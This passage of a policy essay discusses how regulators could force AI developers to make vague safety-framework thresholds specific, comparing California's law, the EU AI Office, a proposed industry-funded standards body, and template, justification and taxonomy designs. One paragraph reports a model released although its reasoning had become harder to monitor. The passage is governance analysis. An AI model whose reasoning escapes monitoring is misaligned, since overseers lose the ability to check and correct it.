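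Schuett and colleagues also want regulators and third parties to supervise closely how developers apply the principles, and governments to build their expertise urgently. California adopted general wording but didn't assign anyone to review frameworks, so Schuett and colleagues' argument offers only limited support for its law. The EU's approach is closer to what they recommend, because the AI Office receives each signatory's framework and can question the company about it.

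Someone also has to write the eventual rules. In June 2026, Google proposed that an industry-funded body, supervised by a federal agency, set safety standards and oversee audits before companies release frontier models (Gondwe, 2026, *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*). Such a body could pay enough to attract specialists and update a test without waiting for Congress. But Gondwe warns that its independence would need protection, because the companies it regulated would help fund and govern it. Google also wants the body to consider "speed to market in a global race", which could make it reluctant to adopt a strict definition of "significant help".

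### A template, a duty to justify, and a public taxonomy

A law can push developers to be specific without choosing their thresholds for them. Three designs would do this in different ways.

A regulator could publish a template, as METR has done unofficially. The FDA's guide to food safety plans is a useful precedent. Companies that follow it will probably have an acceptable plan. They may instead use other measures that provide "an equivalent level of assurance" if they establish scientifically that those measures are adequate. For passage B, a template might supply the missing test, such as METR's comparison with earlier models. But the developer could quickly copy the test even if it didn't suit its model. Coglianese and Lazer also warn that companies may come to treat such guidance as binding. Jonathan Gould made a similar point about the guidance on banks' resolution plans.

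A duty to justify would let the developer keep its wording but require it to explain why help that falls short of "significant" is acceptable. The developer would struggle to do this without stating how much help it had in mind. It might still reply that its experts will judge each case, and the reviewer would have to decide whether that answer was good enough.

Martino Lena proposes, for the next revision of the EU Code, that the AI Office publish a taxonomy of developers' choices. It could follow the Code's stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model, and developers would record the principles behind each decision. The Office could then see which choices were common and question the unusual ones.

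One of Martino Lena's examples shows why better tests wouldn't remove the need for this. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment (roughly, whether it has the aims its developer intended) as the main safeguard. Research can measure how much harder monitoring has become, but not how much loss of oversight is acceptable.

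For passage B, an entry in the taxonomy might read, "We have not set a limit for significant help. Our safety team decides after seeing the results." The threshold would be no more measurable than before, but the developer would have admitted that it was leaving the decision until later. If four competitors had set limits in advance, the Office could ask why this developer had not.

| Design | What the developer of passage B would have to add | Could "significant help" stay undefined? |
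|---|---|---|
| Optional template | Nothing, though it could copy a test and a limit | Yes |
| Duty to justify | Reasons why the threshold keeps risk acceptable | Only if the reviewer accepts case-by-case judgement |
| Public taxonomy | Who decides what is significant, when, and on what principles | Yes, but openly |
| Template with a duty to justify departures | The template's test, or evidence that another is as good | Almost certainly not |

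The combination in the last row, which is roughly the FDA's approach, would be the hardest for passage B to satisfy. The developer couldn't show that its test was as good as the template's without saying what the test was. The taxonomy would still be useful for choices the template didn't cover, such as how to score a model's refusals. The regulator would have to keep the template up to date.
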